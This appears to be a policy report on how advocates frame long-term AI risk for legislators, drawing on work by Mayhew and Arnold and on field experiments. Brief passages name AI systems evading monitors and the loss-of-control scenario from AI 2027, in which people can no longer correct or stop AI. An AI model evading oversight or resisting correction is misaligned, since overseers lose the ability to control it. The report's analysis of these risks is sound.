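# Presenting Long-Term AI Risk to Legislators as a Local, Near-Term Concern

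## Why legislators have little reason to act on risks beyond their term

Advocates of stricter rules for artificial intelligence (AI) worry most about harms that may arrive years from now. The legislators they need to persuade face voters much sooner, and voters judge them largely on what happens now and nearby. Many advocates therefore present the distant danger as a local, near-term one, such as a threat to jobs in the district or to the security of its power grid. In this report, translation means presenting a long-horizon risk through a constituency stake. A long-horizon risk is a harm whose worst effects people expect after the legislator's current term. A constituency stake is a gain or loss that falls on the legislator's constituents and that they can notice before the next election. Direct statement, the alternative to translation, means telling the legislator about the long-horizon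 risk itself, including possible human extinction, without offering a local substitute. Whether translation can work depends on why legislators neglect distant risks. Political scientists have studied that question for some fifty years, mostly in relation to dams, pensions and floods.

A hypothetical member of the US House of Representatives must vote on an amendment to a spending bill. The amendment would require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to let a government office test those models before release, and would give the office money to hire testers. The member's district has a car-parts plant, a half-built data centre and no AI company. The next election is fourteen months away. If the amendment works as its sponsors hope, its main result will be to prevent a disaster, perhaps ten years from now. Two trade associations have written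 about the amendment, but few constituents have.

### The risks, the powers and the four translations

The sponsors are mainly concerned about two kinds of disaster. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their wishes. The other is catastrophic misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm on a vast scale, for example by making a pathogen or attacking many electricity networks at once. Misuse has a human culprit and resembles terrorism, which legislators already know how to discuss, while loss of control has no close precedent. Testing is relevant to both, since testers can check whether a model helps with weapons and whether it evades the people monitoring it.

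A single legislator can do only a modest amount about AI risk. The member can introduce a bill, offer an amendment, vote, question witnesses at a hearing, seek a line in the budget or sign a letter to an agency. The lasting effects of these actions differ greatly. A letter takes an afternoon but is not binding. A budget line pays for testers but has to be renewed. Most bills never become law. An advocate who reports that a legislator "acted" on AI risk may mean any of these actions.

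Advocates have four usual translations to choose from, each with its own frame, the aspect of the issue that a message puts first:

- Jobs: AI may replace workers at the district's plant or call centre, so the member should want to know what new models can do before employers adopt them.
- Procurement: public agencies buy AI systems with taxpayers' money, so they should buy only systems that someone has tested.
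- Infrastructure: data centres draw on local power and water, and AI-assisted attackers could shut off either.
- Security: a hostile state or a criminal group could steal or misuse a model, with a nearby military base or hospital among the targets.

The policies that follow from these frames differ in how directly they address the original risk. A purchasing rule that requires tests of frontier models applies to the systems that might escape control. A retraining grant for laid-off machinists may be good policy, but it addresses the local concern without reducing the long-term risk of losing control of AI.

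### Credit and who can claim it

The standard account of what legislators want from a vote comes from *Congress* (1974) by the political scientist David Mayhew, which sorts what members do to win re-election into three activities. Advertising means spreading the member's name in messages with little content. Credit claiming means acting to convince people that the member personally caused the government to do something they like. Position taking means publicly stating a judgement in a speech, a newsletter or a roll-call vote.

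Credit is scarce because Congress has 535 members, and each needs a believable claim to some part of what the government does. Members usually claim credit for what Mayhew calls a particularized benefit, which goes to a specific person, group or place and is small enough that people can recognise one member as its claimant. The government also appears to hand it out case by case, with the member having some say in who receives it. A dam qualifies, unlike a social security cheque. Because voters expect members to secure dams for their area, a member may even get credit for one he had nothing to do with.

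That generosity does not extend to large matters. Mayhew observes that hardly anyone will believe a member who claims responsibility for a bill to curb inflation. Any credit must be shared with the many other members who supported the bill, and voters have no easy way to check who did what, so their scepticism is sensible. Credit for safer AI is even harder to claim, because voters can at least see prices. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025), a working paper from the Center for Effective Lawmaking, points out that members also have to advertise what they have done before they can benefit from it. That is easier with a dam, which can have a public opening, than with a model that failed a confidential test and went back to its developer.

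Mayhew described three ways around the problem, all relevant to AI. The first is that small, attentive audiences can follow what happens in a subcommittee and reward it. His example is the postal unions of the 1960s, which watched the two Post Office Committees closely and supplied money and volunteers to members who voted their way on pay. AI safety organisations could do the same for the member with the testing amendment, but so could AI companies, which have more money and may want the opposite vote.

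Legislators can also benefit from position taking, which requires them only to say something pleasing, whether or not anything happens afterwards. Mayhew quotes a House member who went home to talk about an act he had sponsored, found that his own role made no impression, and switched to stressing his support for it. A legislator can therefore benefit from a stern speech about AI even if the testing office never opens, and an advocate who counts speeches as successes will overestimate what has changed.

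Mayhew suggests that a legislator facing defeat has reason to take a risk on a new issue. Senator Warren Magnuson, for example, took up consumer protection after a surprisingly narrow win in 1962. By this reasoning, a legislator who might lose their seat might be the best person to approach about an unfamiliar subject like AI testing.

These arguments rest more on what members believe than on measured effects at the polls. Mayhew concedes that it is "extraordinarily difficult to say" how much particularized benefits help members electorally, but in his account members still act on the shared belief that they do. He also deliberately simplifies by treating re-election as the goal from which everything else follows. Some legislators care about policy for its own sake, and some are about to retire.

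### From outcome back to legislator

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold uses the term "traceability" for how easily voters can link an outcome to a particular legislator's action. Voters must notice an effect, connect it with something the government did, and then connect that action with something their own representative visibly did. If any of these steps is missing, the legislator gets neither credit nor blame.

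According to a blog's notes on the book, *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010), how easily citizens notice an effect depends on its size, its timing, how close it falls to them, and whether an instigator is available to point it out. The notes add that when a policy works in several stages, the early effects are much more visible and traceable than the later ones, so citizens attend to the early ones.

The testing amendment takes many steps to produce a benefit. Congress funds an office, the office hires staff, they find a dangerous ability in a model, the developer delays the release and fixes the model, and an attack that might have used that ability never happens. The cost to taxpayers and the delay for the company come before the benefit. Constituents don't notice an attack that never happened, so they have no reason to follow Arnold's trail back to the member's vote.

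According to graduate students' notes in Wikisum's *Arnold*, Arnold's larger puzzle is that members of Congress prefer policies with concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, while voters want the benefits spread widely. Protection from an AI catastrophe is a very diffuse benefit, since it extends to other countries and to people not yet born. Its costs fall on a handful of firms that know they would bear them.

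Traceability also applies to blame, and here it gives the member a reason to vote yes. If an AI system helps someone carry out a mass attack before the next election, an opponent can easily use the permanent roll call record to find the members who voted against testing. Voters can assign this blame after one visible event, but to give credit for prevention they have to imagine an event that did not occur. However, a member can easily escape this blame by voting for almost any measure with AI in its title.

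### When governments do invest in the future

Some democracies have nevertheless raised pension contributions to keep a fund solvent forty years later. Alan Jacobs, in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), compared pension policymaking in four countries to find out when elected governments accept social costs now for larger social benefits later. He argues that such policies must overcome three obstacles. The first is electoral risk, which he traces to the scarcity of voters' attention. The second is prediction, because long-term policies have complicated effects and policymakers may doubt that the gains will come. The third is institutional capacity, because interest groups would often rather win something from one another than pay now for a shared gain later. In a lecture at American University, the public policy scholar Jonathan Boston gave the matching conditions for success: policymakers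 feel electorally safe, they expect high long-term returns for society, and their institutions let them strike a deal with the groups that bear the cost.

Jacobs favors approaching legislators in safe seats, who can survive anger over short-term costs, while Mayhew may favor endangered ones, who need a new issue. These views are compatible if they apply to different requests. An endangered member may gladly give a speech on AI, but a vote that costs a local employer money is easier to get from a member who won by thirty points.

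Prediction is probably the highest of the three hurdles for AI. An actuary can project a pension deficit from birth rates and wages, but nobody can similarly project whether a testing office would prevent a loss of control, because experts disagree about whether the loss would occur and whether tests would catch it. Voters have similar doubts about delayed benefits in general. *Why do citizens discount the future* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports an experiment in which members of the public valued delayed policy benefits less, largely because they were uncertain about the long term. Simple impatience explained less of the difference than critics of short-sighted voters usually assume.

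Translating long-term AI risk into a local, near-term concern lowers the electoral risk of acting, because it gives legislators something to show voters. It doesn't make long-term outcomes easier to predict, since a data centre's electricity bill is no evidence about loss of control. It could even make the problem of institutional capacity worse, because once the debate is about which district gets a contract or a grant, interest groups are again competing over shares, which Jacobs describes as the obstacle.

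### Why voters might punish a careful legislator

In all these accounts, a legislator who invests in prevention at worst goes unrewarded. In the formal model of elections in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019), voters would punish an incumbent who spent more on preventing disasters. These voters are fully rational and know for certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates.

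In the model, politicians know their own motives but voters do not. A voter who sees a large prevention budget cannot tell whether it comes from a conscientious legislator or from one who wants to direct money to friends, and the disaster that would settle the question may not come for decades. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that two of every ten incumbents are self-serving and always spend heavily, while only one of the eight honest incumbents does so because the rest fear suspicion. Two of the three heavy spenders are then self-serving, so voters are right to distrust heavy spending, and their distrust keeps the other seven honest incumbents from it. If all eight honest incumbents spent heavily, four out of five heavy spenders would be honest, but no incumbent can bring that about alone.

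This proves that such an outcome can arise under the model's assumptions, and Gailmard and Patty note that it fits known patterns in voting and disaster policy. The evidence on real voters is mixed. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that US voters rewarded disaster relief but not preparedness. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found in surveys that large majorities favour prevention and candidates who pursue it.

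How an advocate should pitch the testing amendment to the member depends on whether voters are short-sighted or suspicious. If they are short-sighted, the advocate should look for a benefit they can enjoy soon. If they are suspicious, that may backfire, because a testing laboratory in the member's own district looks more like a favour than one elsewhere. Suspicious voters need a way to check that the money does what the member says it does, such as published test results or an outside audit. Mayhew's dam and Gailmard and Patty's disaster budget therefore support different strategies, and an advocate who translates AI risk into local spending is assuming that voters will respond as they do to the dam.

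### How politicians themselves weigh the future

The theories so far concern incentives, but politicians may also simply be impatient people. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested this by giving the same decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens.

In the task about time, respondents chose between $10 million to build a community centre in six months and a larger guaranteed sum in two years. The larger sum rose in steps from $11 million to $25 million, and the researchers recorded the first amount for which each person would wait. On average, politicians were about as patient as the people they represent. The *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* give an average of $14.3 million for 211 members of parliament (95% confidence interval $13.9 million to $14.7 million) and $14.6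 million for 1,538 citizens ($14.4 million to $14.8 million), so the intervals overlap. The article's abstract calls politicians' time preferences "distinct", and the gap between politicians and citizens did vary by country. Canadian members asked for about $1 million less than Canadian citizens to wait, Israeli members asked for about $0.8 million more than Israeli citizens, and Belgian members and citizens asked for the same amount.

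The researchers also mentioned an election to some respondents. The politicians who read about it asked for $14.65 million to wait, compared with $14.00 million for the rest. The difference was in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Members with insecure seats did not react more strongly than members with safe ones.

These averages leave out everyone whose answers were inconsistent, such as a person who would wait for $14 million but not for $17 million. That removed 89 of 300 politicians and about half of the citizens, so the comparison covers only the more careful respondents in each group. The task was also easy for politicians, because a community centre is local, visible and guaranteed, the sort of benefit for which Mayhew's legislators get credit. The experiment shows that politicians will wait for a benefit of that kind, but it doesn't test whether they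 would wait for one that nobody will ever see.

In another task from the same research, politicians responded to a disease outbreak by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble. The share who took the gamble rose from 41% when the results were described as lives saved to 80% when they were described as lives lost. Among citizens, it rose from 36% to 71%. Experience in office did not protect politicians from this framing effect. The two descriptions were equivalent, however, whereas presenting extinction risk as a concern about electricity bills changes the facts under discussion as well as the words.

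A later study used a choice closer to a real vote. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) asked more than 1,500 elected local politicians in Canada, over three years, what to do about a failing bridge. They could choose a quick repair that would last ten years, or a new bridge that would last at least sixty but disrupt traffic for the five years it took to build. A majority chose the new bridge every year. In 2021 the researchers rewrote the question to stress detours, congestion and frustrated residents, and support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. The fall was similar among the 629 politicians who answered both versions. The new wording also cut the time needed for the repair from four months to ten weeks, so the fall reflects a better short-term option as well as a more painful long-term one.

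Nearness to an election made no detectable difference, but the politicians' view of the electorate did. When asked whether voters think about the short or the long term, 48% of the politicians leaned towards the short term and 35% towards the long term. Those who thought voters were short-sighted were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge, and the description of the disruption appeared to affect them more. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas connect this with an older idea, which Arnold shares, that legislators worry more about what the public will think at the next election than about what it thinks today.

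The finding is a correlation based on one survey question. Politicians who favour long-term projects may prefer to believe that voters do too. Canadian local incumbents also win re-election at high rates, which may be why the timing of the next election mattered so little, and a bridge is a familiar object with a known lifespan. Still, both pieces of research suggest that legislators can think past the next election. They suggest that legislators will accept a delay when the benefit is certain and recognisable, but become cautious when the costs are vivid or voters seem unforgiving. An advocate could then try to correct a legislator's view of the voters, which is a different task from finding a local issue to stand in for the risk.

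### A worked example

Simple arithmetic separates the two handicaps of a long-horizon risk, that its benefit comes late and that nobody gets the credit. Let B be the electoral value of a benefit if it came today and every voter credited the member for it. Let s be the chance of surviving each election, n the number of elections before the benefit comes, and c the share of voters who give the member credit. The expected reward is then

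sⁿ × c × B.

Take a benefit five elections away, about ten years for a House member, with a 90% chance of surviving each election and 5% of voters giving credit. The chance of still being in office is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The invented numbers give these results:

| When the benefit comes | Voters giving credit | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five elections away | 5% | about 3% of B |
| This term | 5% | 5% of B |
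| Five elections away | 50% | about 30% of B |
| This term | 50% | 50% of B |

Moving the benefit to the present raises the reward from 3% to 5%. Leaving it in the distant future but making it easy to credit raises the reward to about 30%. With these numbers, whether the member gets credit matters far more than how soon the benefit arrives. The member is fairly likely to still be around in ten years, so delay reduces the reward by less than half, while anonymity reduces it by 95%.

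Whether timing or credit matters more depends on how safe the seat is. For a member with a 60% chance of winning each election, the distant and barely credited benefit is worth about 0.4% of B. Moving it into this term still raises that to 5%, but raising credit to 50% raises it to only about 4%, so timing matters slightly more. Credit matters more once the chance of winning each election exceeds about 63%.

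The result also depends on impatience, which the formula leaves out. Politicians in the community centre task wanted about 43% more money to accept a delay of eighteen months, or roughly 27% a year. If a member applied that rate to a ten-year wait for electoral reward, the distant but well-credited benefit would shrink from 30% of B to under 3%, and the earlier benefit would again be worth more. This is an extreme case, because people seldom discount long delays as steeply as short ones, and some of the 43% may already reflect the fear of losing office. But it shows that credit matters more than timing for legislators who are electorally safe and fairly patient, not for all legislators.

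Substitute measures appeal to legislators because a local benefit that arrives this term, and for which half the voters give credit, brings the same electoral reward as the distant benefit even if voters value it only one-seventeenth as much. Likewise, if half the voters would blame a member for a harm this term, the distant benefit must be worth about seventeen times as much to offset it at the polls. Even an honest, intelligent member who thinks only of re-election will therefore choose a modest retraining grant over a share in preventing a catastrophe.

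### How distant the risk is

This reasoning assumes that the worst effects will come after the legislator's term, and people who follow AI closely disagree about whether they will. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will still be in session then, eight months before the next general election. An automated researcher would not itself be a catastrophe, but it could speed up the development of its successors, so that dangers people had expected in the 2030s or later would arrive sooner, with less time to prepare. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) describes a scenario like this, in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027 and people may lose control of them soon afterwards.

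A company's goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, since the company gains from appearing close to success and loses little if it misses its date. Wider surveys have given later dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 published AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task. Their combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. But they answered in late 2023, before much of the recent progress, and the 50% date was already thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

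Another objection is that even if AI progresses rapidly, its effects will not follow quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that firms and institutions adopt even very capable tools slowly, so large economic changes will take decades. That is a good reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment, but it is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker can use a tool before cautious employers adopt it.

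Term length also matters. A senator elected in November 2026 serves until January 2033. A danger that arrives in 2031 is therefore a current risk for that senator but a long-horizon risk for the House member with the testing amendment, even if both hear the same briefing.

In the worked example, a shorter forecast of when the risk will arrive adds little to the credit a member can expect for acting on it. If the member comes to think there is a one-in-five chance that the benefit will come this term, and otherwise that it is still five elections away, the expected reward rises only from 3.0% of B to 3.4%. A shorter forecast could matter more for blame, because a disaster before November 2028 would be visible and recent, and the vote on testing would be on the record.

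## Experiments on what legislators respond to

The politicians were choosing between an imaginary bridge and an imaginary community centre, and they knew they were answering a survey. A field experiment tests how legislators behave in their ordinary work. Researchers write several versions of a message that an organisation already plans to send, and randomly assign one to each legislator. Advocates normally approach the legislators most likely to agree with them, so if one later sponsors a bill, nobody can tell whether the briefing made a difference. Random assignment should make the groups alike in everything except the message, so a clear difference in what they do afterwards comes from the message.

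Field experiments on legislators have measured actions ranging from clicking a link to casting a recorded vote. Researchers can easily collect clicks from thousands of politicians at once, but measuring votes requires a real bill, a cooperative legislature and fortunate timing. The largest experiments therefore tend to measure the weakest forms of action. The House member with the testing amendment must eventually vote on it, but there is less evidence about votes than about these weaker actions.

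### Two ways of presenting AI

In late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a non-partisan AI think tank sent an email about AI policy to nearly all US state legislators (about 7,300). The think tank was working with Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists who direct a laboratory on AI governance at Purdue University. The email invited legislators to a webinar that December, and it had six versions. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version only described the think tank and linked to its website. The content also had one of two frames. The economic and geopolitical frame covered topics such as US-China competition. The social and ethical frame covered harms such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after an error by facial recognition software.

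The researchers counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by about 30% over the control email. Expert information and each of the two frames did just as well, among both Democrats and Republicans. The result surprised the researchers because AI policy circles put so much weight on technical expertise and economic competitiveness.

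The 30% is a relative increase, so it could mean that responses rose from 10 in every 100 legislators with the control email to 13 with a story, or from 2 to fewer than 3. The tie between the frames does not rule out a modest difference. If one in ten legislators engaged and about 2,400 received each frame, the experiment would probably miss a true gap of less than about 2.5 percentage points, a quarter of the engagement rate.

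For an advocate choosing among the four translations, the tie suggests that framing matters less for getting attention than having something of substance to send. But the experiment did not test a constituency stake, since competition with China is a national concern and the Williams case was local only to legislators from Michigan. It also did not test a warning of human extinction. Because it compared two familiar, moderate ways of talking about AI, its result does not settle whether advocates should translate the risk or state it directly.

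The experiment's age also matters. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged significantly more than others, so the same email might get less engagement once more states have legislated. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how AI policy, which at first appeared bipartisan, can become partisan. A frame that appealed equally to both parties in 2021 may no longer do so. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged much more, so the legislators who most need outside information are the hardest for advocates to reach.

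Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narratives can undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies, even though advocates are commonly advised to tell stories. A legislator may read a moving story to the end and still conclude that the proposed policy is the wrong response to the problem it describes.

### Jobs now or jobs later

The closest experimental test of moving a benefit from the future to the present comes from climate policy. *Encouraging politicians to act on climate* (Pereira, Giger and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used invitations to an April 2021 webinar on how local governments can reach net zero carbon emissions. Oxford Net Zero, a research programme at the University of Oxford, held the webinar and emailed the invitations to 21,932 local officials in the US, the UK, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and France. The analysis covers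 only the 5,298 officials, about a quarter of the total, who opened the email. They came from 1,651 local governments.

The researchers varied three features of the email independently: whether it stressed short-term or long-term benefits, who signed it, and, in the US and the UK, whether it reported local opinion on climate. *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate*, an earlier version of the paper by Pereira, Perez and colleagues, gives the exact wording. The short-term email promised "an immediate economic edge" and new jobs as green recovery policies attracted industry. The long-term email offered "sustainable jobs for the future of your community". Both named the official's city or county.

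The experiment therefore compared a near-term local benefit with a long-term local benefit. Presenting long-term AI risk as a local, near-term concern involves shifting the focus from the future to the present and from a general harm to a local one. The experiment tests the first shift but does not isolate it perfectly, because the short-term email also conveyed more urgency by calling 2021 a pivotal year and urging officials to act now.

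Officials who received the long-term email clicked 0.09 fewer links on average (standard error 0.048). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 fewer links to no difference. Their chance of clicking any link was 1.5 percentage points lower, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Most of the effect came from the US, where it was 0.27 fewer links (standard error 0.12) in the earlier version of the paper. In the five European countries together, the difference was 0.005 links.

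Pereira and colleagues had expected timing to matter less where voters judge parties rather than individual politicians, which may be why American officials reacted more. But with six countries and three outcomes, there were eighteen comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance. Five days after the webinar, all the officials received another email asking them to join Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign in which cities commit to net zero. Those who had read about jobs in the coming decades were about as likely to click the link in that email as those who had read about jobs now.

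Neither email told officials that they could take credit for the jobs, a gap that Pereira and colleagues acknowledge. The small effect of the short-term email fits the worked example, in which credit mattered more than timing for a member with a fairly safe seat. But the support is weak, because almost any theory would predict a small effect from a few sentences in an unsolicited email. A better test would vary credit, for instance by offering some officials a public announcement with their name on it.

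### What the district thinks

If legislators hold back because they think voters are short-sighted, as the bridge survey suggested, an advocate could show them a poll of their own constituents on the long-term risk itself.

In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether giving legislators polls of their own districts affects their votes. The New Mexico legislature met in a special session in 2008 to decide how to use a budget surplus. Butler and Nickerson polled voters in each district about one of the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the lower house the results for their own districts. Members who received the results were much more likely to vote the way their district wanted.

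Two later experiments, in 2017 and 2018, were far less encouraging. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to use an online dashboard that showed what their constituents thought about a range of issues. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% looked at it. Those who did were no better afterwards at judging their constituents' opinions.

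Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. The New Mexico members had to vote within days on the question in the poll. The dashboard used a national survey from 2016, so it covered standing issues on which most legislators had probably made up their minds long before. Reading a short report also takes less effort than visiting a website. Butler and Nickerson measured votes, while Kalla and Porter measured the accuracy of beliefs, and a legislator can follow a poll on one bill without becoming a better judge of public opinion in general. The New Mexico result also comes from one vote in a chamber of 70 members, where a few unusual decisions can make a large difference. Because the studies differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

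The climate webinar experiment falls between the two because officials did not have to log in to anything but also had no vote coming up. Some US officials received an invitation whose main text gave the share of adults in their area who thought global warming would harm future generations and the share who supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. On average, these figures did not increase interest in the webinar. The estimated effect on the chance of clicking was -3.7 percentage points (standard error 3.2), and the estimates for the number of clicks and for the later commitment link were also negative.

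Pereira and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the figures made US officials more responsive to their constituents. They report that a 5-point increase in local support for regulating carbon dioxide was associated with a 10-point increase in the chance of a click, relative to officials who saw no figures. The earlier version of the paper gave 9 points and misplaced a decimal point in the calculation (5 × 0.18 = 0.09). The published calculation, 5 × 0.020 = 0.10, is correct, but the margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 18 points. The article also gives a similar figure of 6.8 points for the commitment link, but the reported coefficient of 0.015 implies 7.5. That result just misses the usual standard for significance (p = 0.067).

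The published coefficients also suggest a more modest interpretation of the 10 points. Among officials who saw no figures, the chance of a click fell by 2.2 points for every extra point of local support, after adjusting for local party strength and other factors. Among those who saw the figures, it fell by 0.2 points, so those in supportive areas were no keener on the webinar than those elsewhere. The 10 points measure the gap between these two trends. The figures removed an odd pattern in which officials in the most supportive areas showed the least interest.

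The same coefficients give the effect of including the figures as −1.486 + 0.020 × S, where S is the percentage of local adults who support regulating carbon dioxide. S ranged from 65% to 85% across US counties.

| Local support for regulating carbon dioxide | Estimated effect of the figures on the chance of a click |
|---|---|
| 65% | −19 points |
| 70% | −9 points |
| 75% | +1 point |
| 80% | +11 points |
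| 85% | +21 points |

Rounding in the published coefficients could shift each estimate by about four points, and the extreme rows depend on the effect being linear. Still, the effect turns positive only at about 74% support, close to the national average of 75%. Officials who learned that two-thirds of local adults supported regulation seem to have been less interested than those who learned nothing. Officials may have expected even higher support, although Pereira and colleagues consider that unlikely. An advocate whose polling shows only lukewarm support in the car-parts district might do better to leave it out of the briefing.

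UK officials did not respond to local figures, possibly because the figures described regions much larger than their constituencies. According to VoxDev's *Climate politics* (2025), politicians in Indonesia underestimate public demand for climate policy, yet fail to act even when researchers tell them what voters want. The article attributes this partly to the political downsides of acting and to the influence of elites, neither of which a poll can remove.

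These results suggest that polling is most promising when, shortly before the vote, the member receives a line or two reporting clearly high support in their own district for the testing amendment itself. Of the experiments here, only the New Mexico one shows polling changing votes, and the later evidence gives no reason to expect much from a general survey of attitudes to AI sent months in advance.

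### Who delivers the information

As a doctoral student, Adam Zelizer spent two years in a southern US state legislature as an intern for its Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of members interested in policy for former soldiers. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes three experiments he ran there. In the first, he briefed 76 legislators one to one over about a month. He had prepared briefings on 16 bills, as he told the Niskanen Center in *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare how the same legislators treated bills he had briefed them on and bills he had not.

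The experiment measured cosponsorship, in which legislators publicly add their names to a bill. Only about one legislator in ten cosponsored a typical veterans bill, and briefings raised that rate by about 5 percentage points, or 60%. If the briefed legislators behaved as fully informed ones would, lack of information prevented nearly 40% of the cosponsorships that the bills could have had.

The content of the briefings seems to have mattered, beyond any effect of a friendly visit as a reminder or a favour. One bill contained a drafting error, so its briefing was critical, and legislators who heard that briefing were less likely to cosponsor the bill or vote for it. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single bill.

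The briefings had their largest effect on legislators whose politics already inclined them towards a bill. Those inclined against it stayed unconvinced, so better information widened the gap between the two groups. For the testing amendment, this would mean a good briefing can turn a vaguely sympathetic member into a public supporter but will seldom convert an opponent. Group discussion had a different effect in another of Zelizer's experiments, where a bipartisan caucus of new members discussed randomly chosen bills and support for those bills rose most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's.

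Legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague also became more likely to support the bill, and this indirect effect was nearly 80% as large as the direct effect of a briefing. It appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which is consistent with members asking colleagues for advice only when they have to vote. For a small organisation, this makes briefings more worthwhile than they look, since one meeting may influence two votes.

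All of this information came from someone working within the legislature. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested whether information works as well when it comes from outside. In the same kind of setting, with 81 legislators and 16 veterans bills, a caucus staffer briefed some members and a citizen advocate gave others the same information. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members personally. Both the staffer and the advocate met face to face with most of the legislators on their lists.

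The staffer's briefings raised support for the bills by about 4 percentage points, while the advocate's had no detectable effect. The raw difference for the staffer was more than 10 points, but two popular bills happened to come up unusually often in the staffer's briefings, and the 4-point estimate corrects for that. The comparison involves just one staffer and one advocate, so some of the gap may come from their personalities. Camp and colleagues think the staffer's non-partisan position made the staffer more credible.

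They also ran three experiments in a northern state with a professional legislature. A college's lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association, emailed around 200 members about spending on higher education and asked for a supportive tweet. The research reports in the emails made no measurable difference, and in the last experiment no legislator in either group tweeted. The emails included local stakes, such as a claim that a matching grant programme had helped create 10,000 jobs across the state and forecasts of the colleges' economic benefits. Mentioning jobs was evidently not enough to make legislators act, but the experiments did not vary the frame, so they do not show whether another argument would have done better. Tweets were also so rare that a small improvement would have been hard to detect.

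Camp and colleagues discuss two other experiments that suggest access matters as much as argument. In Yan (2020), calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In Grose and colleagues (2022), lobbyists gained support when they took a legislator's staffer to dinner but not when they made their case in the capitol building.

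The climate webinar experiment compared a different pair of messengers, a climate scientist and a local councillor, both based in the UK. Each sent half the invitations. European officials were 2.3 percentage points more likely to click when the scientist wrote (p = 0.03). US officials were 4.2 points less likely, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Among US officials who had run on party ballots, Republicans were 14.7 points less likely to respond to the scientist than to the councillor (p = 0.04). Pereira and colleagues connect this with the politicisation of climate science in the US. They also note that American officials may simply have resented advice from a foreign expert. The sender did not affect clicks on the later commitment link in either region.

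Republicans may not react to AI researchers as they did to climate scientists, because AI researchers have not been through thirty years of partisan conflict. The result is more useful as a warning that experts lose their advantage when one party comes to see them as opponents. The findings on briefings are a clearer guide. An organisation that wants the House member to understand frontier model testing might achieve more by giving committee staff accurate material, whether about jobs in the district or loss of control, than by sending its own lobbyist to the member.

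### A trial that counts bills

A large trial in Brazil comes closer to this report's question because it compares two ways of presenting the same bill and tracks what legislatures do with it. *Mobilizing Climate Change Legislation in Brazil* (Dal Bó, 2026) describes an experiment across 2,500 municipalities. In 2,000 of them, online posts aimed at local legislators announce a ready-made bill on adapting to climate change. The posts use one of two framings, which the public registration does not describe. In half of the municipalities under each framing, residents also see a campaign that encourages them to contact their legislators. The other 500 municipalities receive no outreach and serve as the control group.

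The outreach was due to run from March to June 2026, and the trial until 14 December 2026. The registration contains no results. The main outcomes are the number of bills legislators introduce and approve, their votes on climate legislation, and their clicks and replies.

With 1,000 municipalities receiving each framing, the trial is large enough to detect modest effects. If legislators introduced the bill in 10% of municipalities, the trial would probably detect a difference of about four percentage points between the framings. If they introduced it in only 1%, the trial could detect a difference of slightly more than one point, which would mean one framing more than doubled the rate.

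The researchers registered the trial late, on 15 June, when most of the outreach period had passed. Registering in advance stops researchers from picking the outcome that looks best once they have seen the data, and registering late gives less protection against this. The entry also lists several main outcomes, with none marked as the deciding one. If one framing gets more clicks and the other leads to more bills, the bills should count for more.

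Even a clear result would need to be applied to AI with care. Adapting to climate change means drainage, shade and flood defences in a particular town, so its benefits are already local. The testing amendment protects people everywhere, so a local framing needs more steps to connect it to the district.

### From a click to a vote

Clicks have some value as evidence. Legislators receive far more requests than they can read, and a message nobody opens cannot persuade anyone. Advocates can therefore use experiments that measure clicks to learn how to get their messages opened. These experiments also record what legislators do when they believe nobody is watching, which avoids the polite answers people give in surveys.

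However, researchers cannot tell from a click why someone clicked. A member may open a page on AI testing because she likes the idea, because she plans to speak against it, or because the title looked strange. A warning about human extinction could draw many clicks from readers who think it absurd. Clicks may also come from staff or from security software that checks links in incoming emails. The software's clicks should be about equally common for every version of a message, so they would hide real differences more often than create false ones.

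Even the outcome that Pereira and colleagues call a policy commitment was a click on a link inviting officials to join Race to Zero, and an official who clicked may have read the page and closed it. The researchers had planned to record registrations, attendance and actual pledges, but could not because most officials registered from a different email address or through an assistant, and the organisation running the pledges did not supply the dates. The differences between senders and between time frames had already disappeared when this outcome was measured, less than three weeks after the first email.

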